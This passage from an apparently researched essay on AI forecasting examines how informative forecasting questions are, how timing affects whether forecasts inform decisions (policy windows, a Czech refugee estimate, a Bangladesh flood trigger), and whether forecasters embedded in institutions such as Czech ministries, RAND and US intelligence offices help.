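| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
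| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |
| A question about language models playing chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 40. Among later questions, the ratio was eleven to one, but that result could more easily be due to chance.

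The exact ratios deserve little weight. One superforecaster thought the loss of freedoms had only a 0.5 percent chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold. Without that person's answer, the question's score would fall from 3.55 to about 0.5 percent. The researchers had also selected most of the 13 questions from the 75 because they did well in an earlier round, while the platform questions were simply popular. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't surprising that questions chosen to be informative did better. The scores also rely on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can test until the first questions are resolved.

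The "value of information" measure used by McCaslin and colleagues captures how much beliefs about extinction change, not how much a decision improves. Learning that AI had killed over a million people, the subject of the top question, would be very informative, but by then a minister would have little need for a forecast. Researchers could adapt the interviews to ask officials which earlier events would change their decisions, and how long before the danger those events would have to occur.

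Conditional trees can also make signs of danger look like causes of it, because the researchers didn't require the links to be causal. On average, the experts who answered the question about basic freedoms thought such an event would nearly double the chance of extinction. Commenting on FRI's summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why, since a frightening incident might also push governments to act and so reduce the risk. FRI replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of its projects a similar group said they would be less worried about extinction after incidents that killed many people, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

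### One forecast for many users

It can be reasonable to ask questions that fit no particular decision, because a funder, a minister and a company can each compare the same forecast of how quickly AI is improving with their own threshold for acting. 80,000 Hours cited a Metaculus forecast when it changed its strategy, although nobody had written the question for a careers charity. Rosenberg says the International AI Safety Report and the AI Index, two major reports for policymakers, cite FRI's research prominently.

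The Swift Centre's representative accepts part of this argument, although he thinks funders have spent far too much on forecasting platforms. In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he supported spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep platforms like Metaculus running as a public source of information.

General indicators still need to measure something that many users care about. The hardest software task AI can complete is probably relevant to more decisions than an Atari game. Users also differ in what they find informative. In the conditional trees study, of the questions they rated, the experts expected to learn the most from whether anyone had built a safe AGI by 2070. The answer would remove almost 15 percent of their uncertainty about extinction, but less than half a percent of the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute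 found a similar split in its earlier collaboration between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. The worried group cared most about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

There is less reason to share forecasts as they get cheaper. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and to let policy researchers ask their own precise questions and supply confidential documents. Writing the questions is also getting cheaper. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. In one step, an agent breaks a question into smaller ones, which must be unambiguous, different from each other and useful for the final forecast. A ministry could have an agent start from a decision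 instead, if its officials can say what they are deciding and which options they would seriously consider.

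## Do forecasts arrive in time?

A forecast that answers the right question still can't help if it comes at the wrong time. It may come too late. If the invented funder makes its grant on March 1, a forecast of 55 percent on April 1 can't change that grant. It may come too early, say two years before the funder has any money to give, and then someone has to remember that it exists. Or it may be out of date by the time the funder reads it, because AI has changed since it was made. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Forecasters who start years ahead to avoid being late are more likely to find that nobody is ready to listen, or that their numbers are out of date by the time somebody is.

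### When governments are ready to act

The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of why timing matters in government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He argued that three things happen more or less separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out possible policies, and the political situation changes. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, he noticed this pattern while working on American health and transport policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's "policy window" as an often fleeting opportunity to bring the three together.

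A new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood can open a policy window, according to a summary in the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners. The window can close because the problem seems to be fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or people can't agree on a solution. So specialists often need to have a policy ready before politicians want one.

Congress in 2026 fits this account fairly well. A researcher who started a year-long study after the Hugging Face attack would still have been working on it when all three major AI bills were public. But none of the bills had become law by early December, so there was still time to influence the details, where forecasts are most likely to help.

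Forecasters can plan for some windows, such as elections, annual budgets and laws that are due to expire. They can't plan for a crisis, and Kingdon's theory helps little because a window is far easier to recognise after a law has passed than while it is open. Approaching officials early is also risky. Czech Priorities, a Prague think tank that has made forecasts for many ministries, warns that officials who spend a lot of time on questions they can't yet act on may come to dislike forecasting.

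### How long forecasts take

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, 2025) collected one set of answers between August 18 and September 15, 2025, and released the results on November 10. The Forecasting Research Institute was about twice as fast with the panel's survey the following spring. It took longer with a survey of 69 leading economists and several hundred other people about AI's economic effects, which ran from mid-October to the end of February (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

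| | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | | | |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Survey opened April 20 | Results published June 2 | 6 weeks |
| Expert panel, autumn 2025 | Survey opened August 18 | Results published November 10 | 12 weeks |
| Survey on AI and the economy | Survey opened mid-October 2025 | Results out by April 2, 2026 | 5½ months |
| Czech policy tournament | Forecasting began October 2022 | Final report September 18, 2023 | 11 months |
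| **Decisions** | | | |
| OpenAI's release of Astra | First warning August 7, 2026 | Release September 3 | 4 weeks |
| Three major AI bills in Congress | Attack disclosed July 2026 | All three public by early December | 4 to 5 months |
| Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants | Call opened November 2023 | Call closed July 2024 | 8 months |

Even the fastest of these forecasts would have been too slow for OpenAI if the company had commissioned it after the first warning about Astra. Most of them could have been ready in time to inform the benchmark grants. The table slightly understates how long the forecasts took, because it leaves out the time spent designing questions. Czech Priorities began preparing its tournament in the summer of 2022 and published *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* in 2023, so the whole project took more than a year.

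But a client doesn't have to wait for publication. The Czech forecasters spent only three weeks on each topic, and the ministries received the reports while the tournament was still running. AI forecasters could cut those three weeks to almost nothing. They would do less to shorten the stage before that, when Czech Priorities met with each ministry several times to find out what it needed.

### Overtaken before publication

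AI can change a lot in the time it takes to publish a study. Suppose some AI ability doubles every four months (an invented rate). By the time a six-week panel survey reports, the ability is about 1.3 times its level when the survey opened. After 12 weeks it is 1.6 times that level, and after 11 months almost seven times.

A forecast can be proved wrong before officials can read it. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 46 experts and 22 top forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the best team. FRI did not announce the study until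 July 1 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The study's conditional forecasts were still useful after its predicted date turned out to be wrong. The median expert had put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. An official who read the study in July could ignore the date and start from the higher figure. The experts also estimated that the risk would be 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that safeguards on AI models together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring it down to 0.4 percent. That comparison is useful whenever AI gains that ability. Conditional forecasts can also become outdated, since experts who have just been surprised by AI might want to revise all their estimates.

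FRI also checked the latest model and published the result alongside the forecasts, which other forecasters could easily do. Another solution is to ask the same question again. In spring 2026 the expert panel updated its answers to a question from its first survey, in summer 2025. But most of a year is still a long gap in this field. During the spring survey, the record for the longest software task doubled in three weeks.

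### Waiting for a track record

The forecasts that officials most want often can't be checked in time. In the Czech tournament, ministries wanted long-term questions because they were revising long-term plans, and nearly every question would have been long-term if Czech Priorities had not worked hard to prevent it. Such questions "just linger unresolved", so the organisers could not measure or reward accuracy on them.

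Suppose a minister has to decide in 2027 whether to build a national laboratory for testing AI, and wants advice from people who are good at ten-year forecasts of AI. If forecasters answer ten-year questions today, the minister won't know who was good at them until 2036. By then the forecasters will have had one chance to learn from their mistakes, while people answering three-month questions could have had about 40. Scores for shorter-term questions can also take years. FRI's existential risk tournament ended in October 2022, and the institute announced its first accuracy results in September 2025. Most of the people who answered the tournament's questions about 2100 will die before those questions can be scored.

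Czech Priorities' answer is to use attractive short-term questions to find good forecasters, then put long-term questions to a smaller group of them. This makes sense if people who forecast well three months ahead also forecast well ten years ahead. FRI's tournament gives some reason to doubt that, because participants' early accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about the dangers by 2100. Officials who can't wait for a track record may do better to make smaller, reversible commitments and spend more once the signs are clearer.

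### Ukrainian refugees in the Czech Republic

The best example of a forecast arriving in time comes from outside AI. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. By March 7 the Czech Republic had issued 71,808 visas to people fleeing the war, and the Czech Interior Ministry (2022) said it could not tell how many would seek protection.

Czech Priorities turned a quick estimate by its forecasters into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees, and used them in a study with the research organisation PAQ Research. *Integrace ukrajinských uprchlíků v ČR 2022+* (Kment, Prokop, Levinský and colleagues, 2022) came out on March 16, 20 days after the invasion of Ukraine, with recommendations on housing, schools and jobs. According to Czech Priorities, several ministries used the study to design support programmes. The International Organization for Migration reported that the country had registered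 433,071 refugees by the end of December, a number between the two scenarios.

The forecasters were quick because they were already a team. Czech Priorities had recruited 60 of them through a 2021 tournament it designed with crises such as epidemics and international conflicts in mind. Staff from the ministries of education, labour and regional development also contributed to the study, so some of its intended readers knew about it before it came out. Officials could also use the forecast of refugee numbers to plan spending. Kment and colleagues estimated that an intensive programme to help refugee children in primary schools would cost 1.2 to 2.1 billion crowns, depending on how many refugees came.

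It is less clear whether the forecasting team made the difference. An annex to the study attributes its estimates to figures from the UN refugee agency, past wars and the judgment of three named experts, and doesn't mention the team. The estimates assume that 7.5 percent of refugees would go to the Czech Republic. The UN agency was planning for up to four million refugees, so simple multiplication gives 300,000, which is the lower scenario.

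Czech Priorities also says that widely circulated estimates at the time were only in the tens of thousands. But Radio Prague International's *Czech municipalities preparing emergency accommodation as refugees pour in* reports that the interior minister said the number could soon reach 400,000. Mobile phone data at that point suggested that 200,000 had already arrived. The government's strategy, *Stanovení strategických priorit vlády ČR ke zvládání uprchlické vlny* (2022), followed on April 13, four weeks after the study. It had scenarios of 250,000–300,000, 500,000–600,000 and one million. The first two look similar to the study's, but more than 250,000 people already had protection by then, so the lowest scenario mostly described the existing situation.

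The study was clearly on time and probably useful. The claim that ministries acted on it comes from the forecasters themselves, and nobody has shown what the ministries would have done without it.

### Agreeing the response in advance

Another way to avoid being late is to decide what to do before the forecast arrives. Humanitarian agencies do this by agreeing on a trigger, a plan, and funding. When a forecast passes the trigger, they can carry out the plan without first having to persuade anyone or raise money.

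*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a case from Bangladesh. On July 4, 2020, forecasts for the Jamuna River gave a more than 50 percent chance of a one-in-five-year flood. This set off preparations, including phone calls to check the details of poor households. On July 11 a second trigger, a water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark, released money from a UN emergency fund. Three days later the World Food Programme began sending 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. The money arrived on average a week before the flood peaked where they lived. After the previous year's flood, cash from the same fund had taken 100 days to arrive.

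The researchers compared recipients with households on the same lists that got nothing because they lacked a working account with the mobile payment company.

| Outcome | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| An adult went a full day without food during the flood (recalled five months later) | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day (three months later) | 80% | 84% |
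| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 (three months later) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

These gains are modest, apart from the large fall in hunger during the flood, which relies on people's memories. The payments weren't assigned at random, and recipients were slightly better educated, although the researchers adjusted for this. More importantly, the comparison households received no payment, rather than the same payment later. The study is therefore good evidence that cash before a flood helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Households paid a day earlier seemed to do slightly better on two measures, but that could easily be chance.

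Pople and colleagues credit the programme's success to Bangladesh's very accurate river forecasts, which rest on decades of investment and favourable geography. AI has no comparable forecasts. Engineers know from past floods what happens when a river reaches a given height, but nobody knows which AI test score comes before a disaster. Forecasters also learn within days whether a flood warning was right, but ten years without a major epidemic wouldn't show that a warning about AI raising the risk was false. Even if AI has raised that risk to 1.5 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one is still 86 percent.

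False alarms are also more wasteful in AI. If the Jamuna hadn't flooded, the money would still have gone to poor families, who would have spent most of it on food. Stopping a large training run for a year over a false alarm would waste a great deal. If a response costs a quarter as much as the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile only if the alarm is right more than a quarter of the time, and nobody can estimate from experience how often AI alarms are right.

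Triggers for AI therefore make most sense when the response is cheap or useful anyway, such as extra security testing. AI companies' capability thresholds are also triggers, but the companies have often left the exact response to be decided later, whereas the World Food Programme decided its response in advance. The invented funder could copy the Bangladeshi arrangement more closely by setting aside money for fast work and promising to release it once an agreed panel puts the chance of powerful AI coming soon above 46 percent. It would need to review that figure every few months, because triggers can become outdated as easily as forecasts.

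## Does placing forecasters inside institutions help?

An embedded forecaster works inside the institution that makes the decision, either on its staff or on secondment from another employer. The forecaster can get to know officials and learn what they are choosing between and when they have to choose. One appointment could therefore reduce distrust, make forecasting questions more relevant and improve their timing. For the invented funder, information was worth up to four times as much when trust, relevance and good timing went together as when they were independent of each other.

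Whether placing forecasters inside an institution helps depends a lot on what it asks them to do. Working for the same organisation isn't enough. Traders on the US intelligence community's prediction market had top-secret clearances and used the agencies' own network, yet analysts almost never cited their forecasts.

### Four models

Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, an essay for the foreign-policy reform group fp21, describes four ways a government could use forecasts.

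| Model | What forecasters do | What the institution must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Offer many forecasts for officials to consult | Read them | Officials can pick the ones they already agree with |
| Early warning | Watch for one kind of danger, such as mass killings | Host a specialist team and pay attention to its warnings | Officials play no part in the forecasts and may ignore them |
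| Policy evaluation | Estimate how likely each option is to succeed | Set checkable goals and share its options before choosing | It is slower, costs more and intrudes on officials' territory |
| Decision-making | Forecast every factual claim behind a policy | Rebuild its whole decision process | No government is likely to attempt it soon |

Most AI forecasts reach governments through the analytical model, in which, as Spokojny describes it, forecasters produce forecasts and hope officials will use them. He prefers policy evaluation, partly because officials would have to define success before they act. But policy evaluation relies on conditional forecasts, which can make a good policy look harmful if governments mostly adopt it when danger is high. He also says nobody has rigorously studied how well policy evaluation works.

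In the decision-making model, officials break a policy into steps and forecast each one. Spokojny uses the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. The weapons have to arrive, soldiers have to learn to use them, and so on until Russia withdraws. For an invented AI example, suppose a government wants to require safety tests for new models. It has a 90 percent chance of opening a laboratory in time, a 70 percent chance of then hiring good enough staff, a 50 percent chance that their tests would detect a dangerous model, and an 80 percent chance that the developer would then hold the model back. The chance that all four steps succeed is about 25 percent. Guaranteeing the laboratory would raise it only to 28 percent, while improving the tests from 50 to 70 percent would raise it to 35 percent. Officials could use that comparison to decide where to spend money, even if the minister never saw the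 percentages.

Policy evaluation suits a secondment, because the forecaster needs to see confidential options while they are still open. For early warning, a permanent team is a better fit because it can watch one danger for years. Britain already has staff who could do this work. According to the Institute for Government's *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government* (2024), the Joint Data and Analysis Centre grew out of the government's Covid Taskforce and had about 100 people and a budget of about £10 million a year. Some of its teams worked on foresight, which is broader than forecasting and includes scenarios and scanning for new trends.

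Training spreads the skills more widely but leaves nobody in particular responsible for producing forecasts. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* sets the goal of getting every British civil servant to think routinely about the future. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends fitting forecasting into the structured techniques that American intelligence analysts already use. That is probably the easier approach, if analysts resemble the American cities that mostly kept changes to letters they were already sending.

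Outside partners can supply forecasts, and if they meet officials often enough, they may get much of the benefit of being embedded in the institution.

### The Czech project

FORPOL, a policy tournament that Czech Priorities ran from October 2022 to March 2023, is the closest thing to a test of this. Czech Priorities staff wrote nearly all of the 54 questions with 16 public institutions and ministry departments. An average of 72 forecasters took part, and the partners received 16 reports that gave reasons as well as probabilities. Some of the 16 partners were part of the same body. In an interim list from Czech Priorities, the education ministry appears three times, with questions on delayed school entry, the demand for teachers, and lifelong learning. The list also includes a political party's institute, a polling organisation, and a charity that teaches women IT skills.

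A handful of partners had acted on the reports by September 2023, and Czech Priorities gives two examples. The first concerned foreclosures and debt relief. About 6 percent of Czechs had debts in arrears, and officials were redesigning the relief process under heavy lobbying and with too few staff. In the second, the Slovak finance ministry had asked how likely extreme outcomes for the European economy were, to check its own judgments. The announcement doesn't describe what either government did differently as a result. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in longer-term planning, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

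Only about a quarter of promising leads lasted to the end of the process. If all 16 partners lasted that long, there were about 64 promising leads, and if "a handful" means four or five, 6 to 8 percent of those leads ended in action. That is a low rate for a project that let officials choose the topics and met with each of them several times.

The organisers warn others not to expect large, measurable effects. Big policy changes depend on so much other information and negotiation that nobody can trace them to one forecast, and the traceable effects usually involve single, smaller decisions. This is a fair point about measurement, but it also means that a project with large hidden effects would be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

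Czech Priorities' partners usually lacked a strong enough reason to act on the forecasts when they had chosen a topic because it was generally useful or might support their case. The organization had more success when the forecasts fed into work already under way, as the refugee estimates did. Its staff held follow-up meetings to plan what partners would do with a report, and sometimes drafted the emails for partners to forward. Naming well-known experts on a report did little to increase partners' own trust in it, but helped when the report went to other departments.

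Some obstacles were mundane. Officials didn't want probabilities in only one chapter of a long document because it would look inconsistent, so Czech Priorities recommends choosing subjects that get their own report. Its staff also found that officials had little time for a months-long project, so the forecasters had to do most of the organising. An embedded forecaster might ease the time problem, since the work would be part of somebody's job.

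The organisers ended up more interested in working from outside institutions. An outside group can look for curious officials in any ministry and at any level, whereas a secondee is limited to one host. They were surprised to find interest at the Czech state's main research funder, but this may be weaker evidence about officials in general than they thought, because the same agency had paid for their previous tournament, according to an earlier post by Czech Priorities.

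FORPOL is reasonable evidence that patient outsiders can get some officials to use forecasts. It had no comparison group of ministries that hosted a forecaster, or that received the same reports without the meetings, so it can't show whether embedding forecasters would have worked better.

### Clearance and procurement

Newport says a bare percentage will probably fail at clearance, when senior officials and the minister's private office check a paper before the minister sees it. He led the Treasury team on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine, and he worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. He doubts that most ministers would know what to do with a probability.

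Newport therefore thinks a realistic goal is a better-argued memo. A forecaster on the team that writes the memo can make sure it covers the main risks, and that improvement remains even if someone deletes the number, whereas an outsider who submits only a number would then have contributed nothing to the memo. But this kind of influence is even harder to prove, because the final advice contains no trace of the forecast. Newport's business would also benefit if funders accepted that such effects are real but invisible.

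Newport also describes how procurement (the government's process for buying goods and services) keeps small providers out. A few years ago, the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were both interested in forecasting workshops. Newport couldn't find anyone to fund the workshops, or to cover his costs for the six months that procurement would take. If a firm with three employees costs £15,000 a month to run (an invented figure), it would spend £90,000 before its first payment, which few workshops would earn back.

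A year later, he joined the Swift Centre to help with a funded study of what stops governments from using forecasts. He felt he already knew the answer, and admits he may sound resentful. Even so, his story shows that a ministry can want forecasting help and not get it. Donors could solve this problem cheaply by paying for the waiting period.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests an alternative in which a research centre that the US government already funds would run the forecasting, and officials from bodies such as the National Security Council would help write the questions. This would bring decision-makers into the forecasting process instead of placing forecasters inside institutions. Officials would also get a simple way to request forecasts, and someone would later review how the forecasts had affected decisions. Almost no government forecasting projects have included such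 a review.

### Present efforts

The Swift Centre is trying out embedding forecasters in institutions. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, its representative wrote that it was advising a British minister's team on a central part of the minister's policy. He was also about to start a secondment to what he called one of the country's most influential decision-making committees, to improve its forecasting and scenario analysis. He named neither the minister nor the committee, and there are no public results yet. The secondment could provide unusually good evidence if committee members wrote down their probabilities and preferred options before hearing his.

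The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has already ended, was a larger attempt to bring forecasters closer to policy. It began as Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University's CSET, and became INFER at the University of Maryland in 2022, with seed money from Open Philanthropy. According to RAND, INFER aimed to expand eventually to classified government sites. RAND took over the platform in 2024. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its researchers and the policymakers they support could request questions. Staff then broke each broad question into smaller ones that forecasters could answer.

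*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND, 2024) reports that RAND had hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with its analysts and teach them forecasting. Other projects covered Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election and China's progress in making lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips. In the chip project, researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. But the review mostly describes how policymakers would benefit, and gives no example of a decision that changed.

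In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. By August 2026 it had shut the platform and left only an archive, where RAND gives no reason for the closure. The archive lists 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people over seven seasons and 183,752 written explanations, or about nine for every ten forecasts. A lack of reasoning therefore can't have been the main problem.

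Founders Pledge has funded a newer attempt at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London security think tank. According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, the programme will apply forecasting to strategic risks, use AI forecasters, and embed forecasting methods within NATO governments. This is very probably the grant that the charity's sceptical employee described, which was meant more to spread good habits than to produce forecasts. A fair evaluation would therefore look at how officials reason and make decisions, as well as the accuracy of the programme's forecasts.

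### The risk of pleasing the host

An embedded forecaster depends on the people who receive the forecasts. Spokojny worries that asking forecasters to judge policy options would pull them into political fights and threaten their objectivity. Even without explicit pressure, a forecaster who wants the placement renewed may avoid certain questions or round down an unwelcome estimate.

Even a small adjustment to a forecast can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the invented funder's embedded forecaster privately thinks there is a 55 percent chance that AI comes soon, but reports 45 percent because they know the director prefers slow field-building. The funder would switch to fast work at 46 percent, so it sticks with field-building. At the forecaster's private estimate, field-building is worth 52.5 units and fast work is worth 64. Nobody could tell from one outcome that the forecaster had lowered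 the estimate.

The danger is greater when leaders punish unwelcome analysis. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff are learning from a campaign of firings and cancelled security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. If so, an embedded forecaster would have little freedom to use the access that outsiders lack.

Other departments may also distrust a forecaster who works for a rival department. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that forecasts should come from an office trusted across government, or analysts might dismiss them because of where they were made.

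An institution can reduce these risks by having forecasters record their forecasts before they learn what their bosses want, and by asking an outside group some of the same questions. A persistent gap between the two groups' forecasts would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that the insiders know something the outsiders don't. Outside forecasters aren't fully independent either, since they have donors and clients to please.

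### When leaders change

In 2025, the officials overseeing two of the best-known American offices for long-range analysis moved to close them. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had compared the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals since 1973. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would close the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the government's *Global Trends* reports, and accused it of pursuing a partisan agenda. Both offices mainly produced strategic analysis rather than numerical forecasts, but a forecasting team in the same position would have been just as vulnerable to closure.

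Gabbard's former office has been unstable since then. In June 2026 its acting director, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 people in less than a week (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). Staff on loan were believed to have returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). Secondees are especially easy to remove because the host can end the arrangement without firing anyone.

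Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026) reports that by October a new director, Jay Clayton, was undoing changes that both Gabbard and Pulte had made. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that the office's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining responsibilities, although relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense. These changes may make room for long-range work again, but they don't mean that the Strategic Futures Group has returned. Officials in the study of the intelligence market had most often wanted this same office to run a new platform.

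Forecasting programs outside government also close, as RAND's initiative and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund did. But the RAND platform had survived two changes of host before the initiative closed, which a team inside one agency could hardly have done. A government that wants forecasting to last might keep the records and some of the forecasters at an outside body, and lend people from there to whichever office currently wants them.

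### Champions and mandates

The American officials had suggested two other remedies, a senior champion and a rule requiring analysts to mention forecasts in their reports. They thought a champion could act quickly. One told Samotin and colleagues that the ideal champion was an undersecretary or "someone who controls money". Another thought that putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would make other offices want to use them too. A third expected a few stories about forecasts changing a senior official's decision to persuade more analysts than any careful study of accuracy.

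But champions leave, as the advocates of Google's first prediction market did. A legal duty would be harder for a new leader to drop. "Unless it's in law, it's too loose," said one official, who thought the system produces only what someone has mandated. Another official hoped a rule would stop people from cherry-picking evidence as a report moved up the chain of command.

The opponents of a mandate feared that analysts would treat the forecasts as a formality or come to resent them. Europeans who use foresight in research policy have a similar worry. *Booklet on Mutual Learnings*, by Pazour, Hebáková and Vančurová, draws on five meetings of officials and practitioners in 2024 and 2025. Participants found that foresight worked best when its timing matched real decisions and leaders supported it, but warned that rigid procedures could make it less open to new ideas. The participants already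 favoured foresight, and Pazour and colleagues don't claim to measure its effects.

Samotin and colleagues asked about requiring analysts not just to mention a forecast but to explain why they disagreed with it, and some officials liked that part most. Analysts would have to read a forecast to write a sensible objection to it, whereas they could tick a box without thinking. Their explanations would also leave a dated record of what they believed and why, which researchers could later compare with the outcome. The requirement would probably work best if it covered only a few important decisions, since analysts who had to write an explanation for every report would soon start copying old ones.

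These remedies also work together. A champion can create an embedded post and protect it at first, and a legal duty can give the forecaster a reason to be present when decisions are made, even after the champion leaves.

### What an insider can't fix

Embedding forecasters should help most with choosing the question, because a forecaster who attends officials' meetings can notice an assumption that nobody has examined. It should also help with deadlines, because an insider can see a decision coming and give a rough estimate that afternoon. Officials may also be more willing to listen to someone they know, if they resemble the policymakers who gave much weight to local experts' advice.

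But working inside a ministry doesn't make anyone better at predicting AI. The expert panels that underestimated it would have been just as wrong inside a ministry, and their colleagues might have believed them more readily. An institution should therefore check forecasters' records on AI before bringing them in, and let them draw on other people's estimates. A ten-year forecast also still takes ten years to score, and estimating a policy's effects remains difficult. A member of Czech Priorities, replying to a question about FORPOL, said estimating these effects might have deserved its own project.

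Forecasters inside an institution usually have no authority over its decisions. Kokotajlo forecast AI progress at OpenAI but, by his own account, couldn't get the company to move many resources to safety. Cotra was in a stronger position at Open Philanthropy because she came to oversee grants. Other institutions could combine the two roles by training people who already control budgets to forecast. Those people would be judging their own plans, so someone else would need to check their forecasts.
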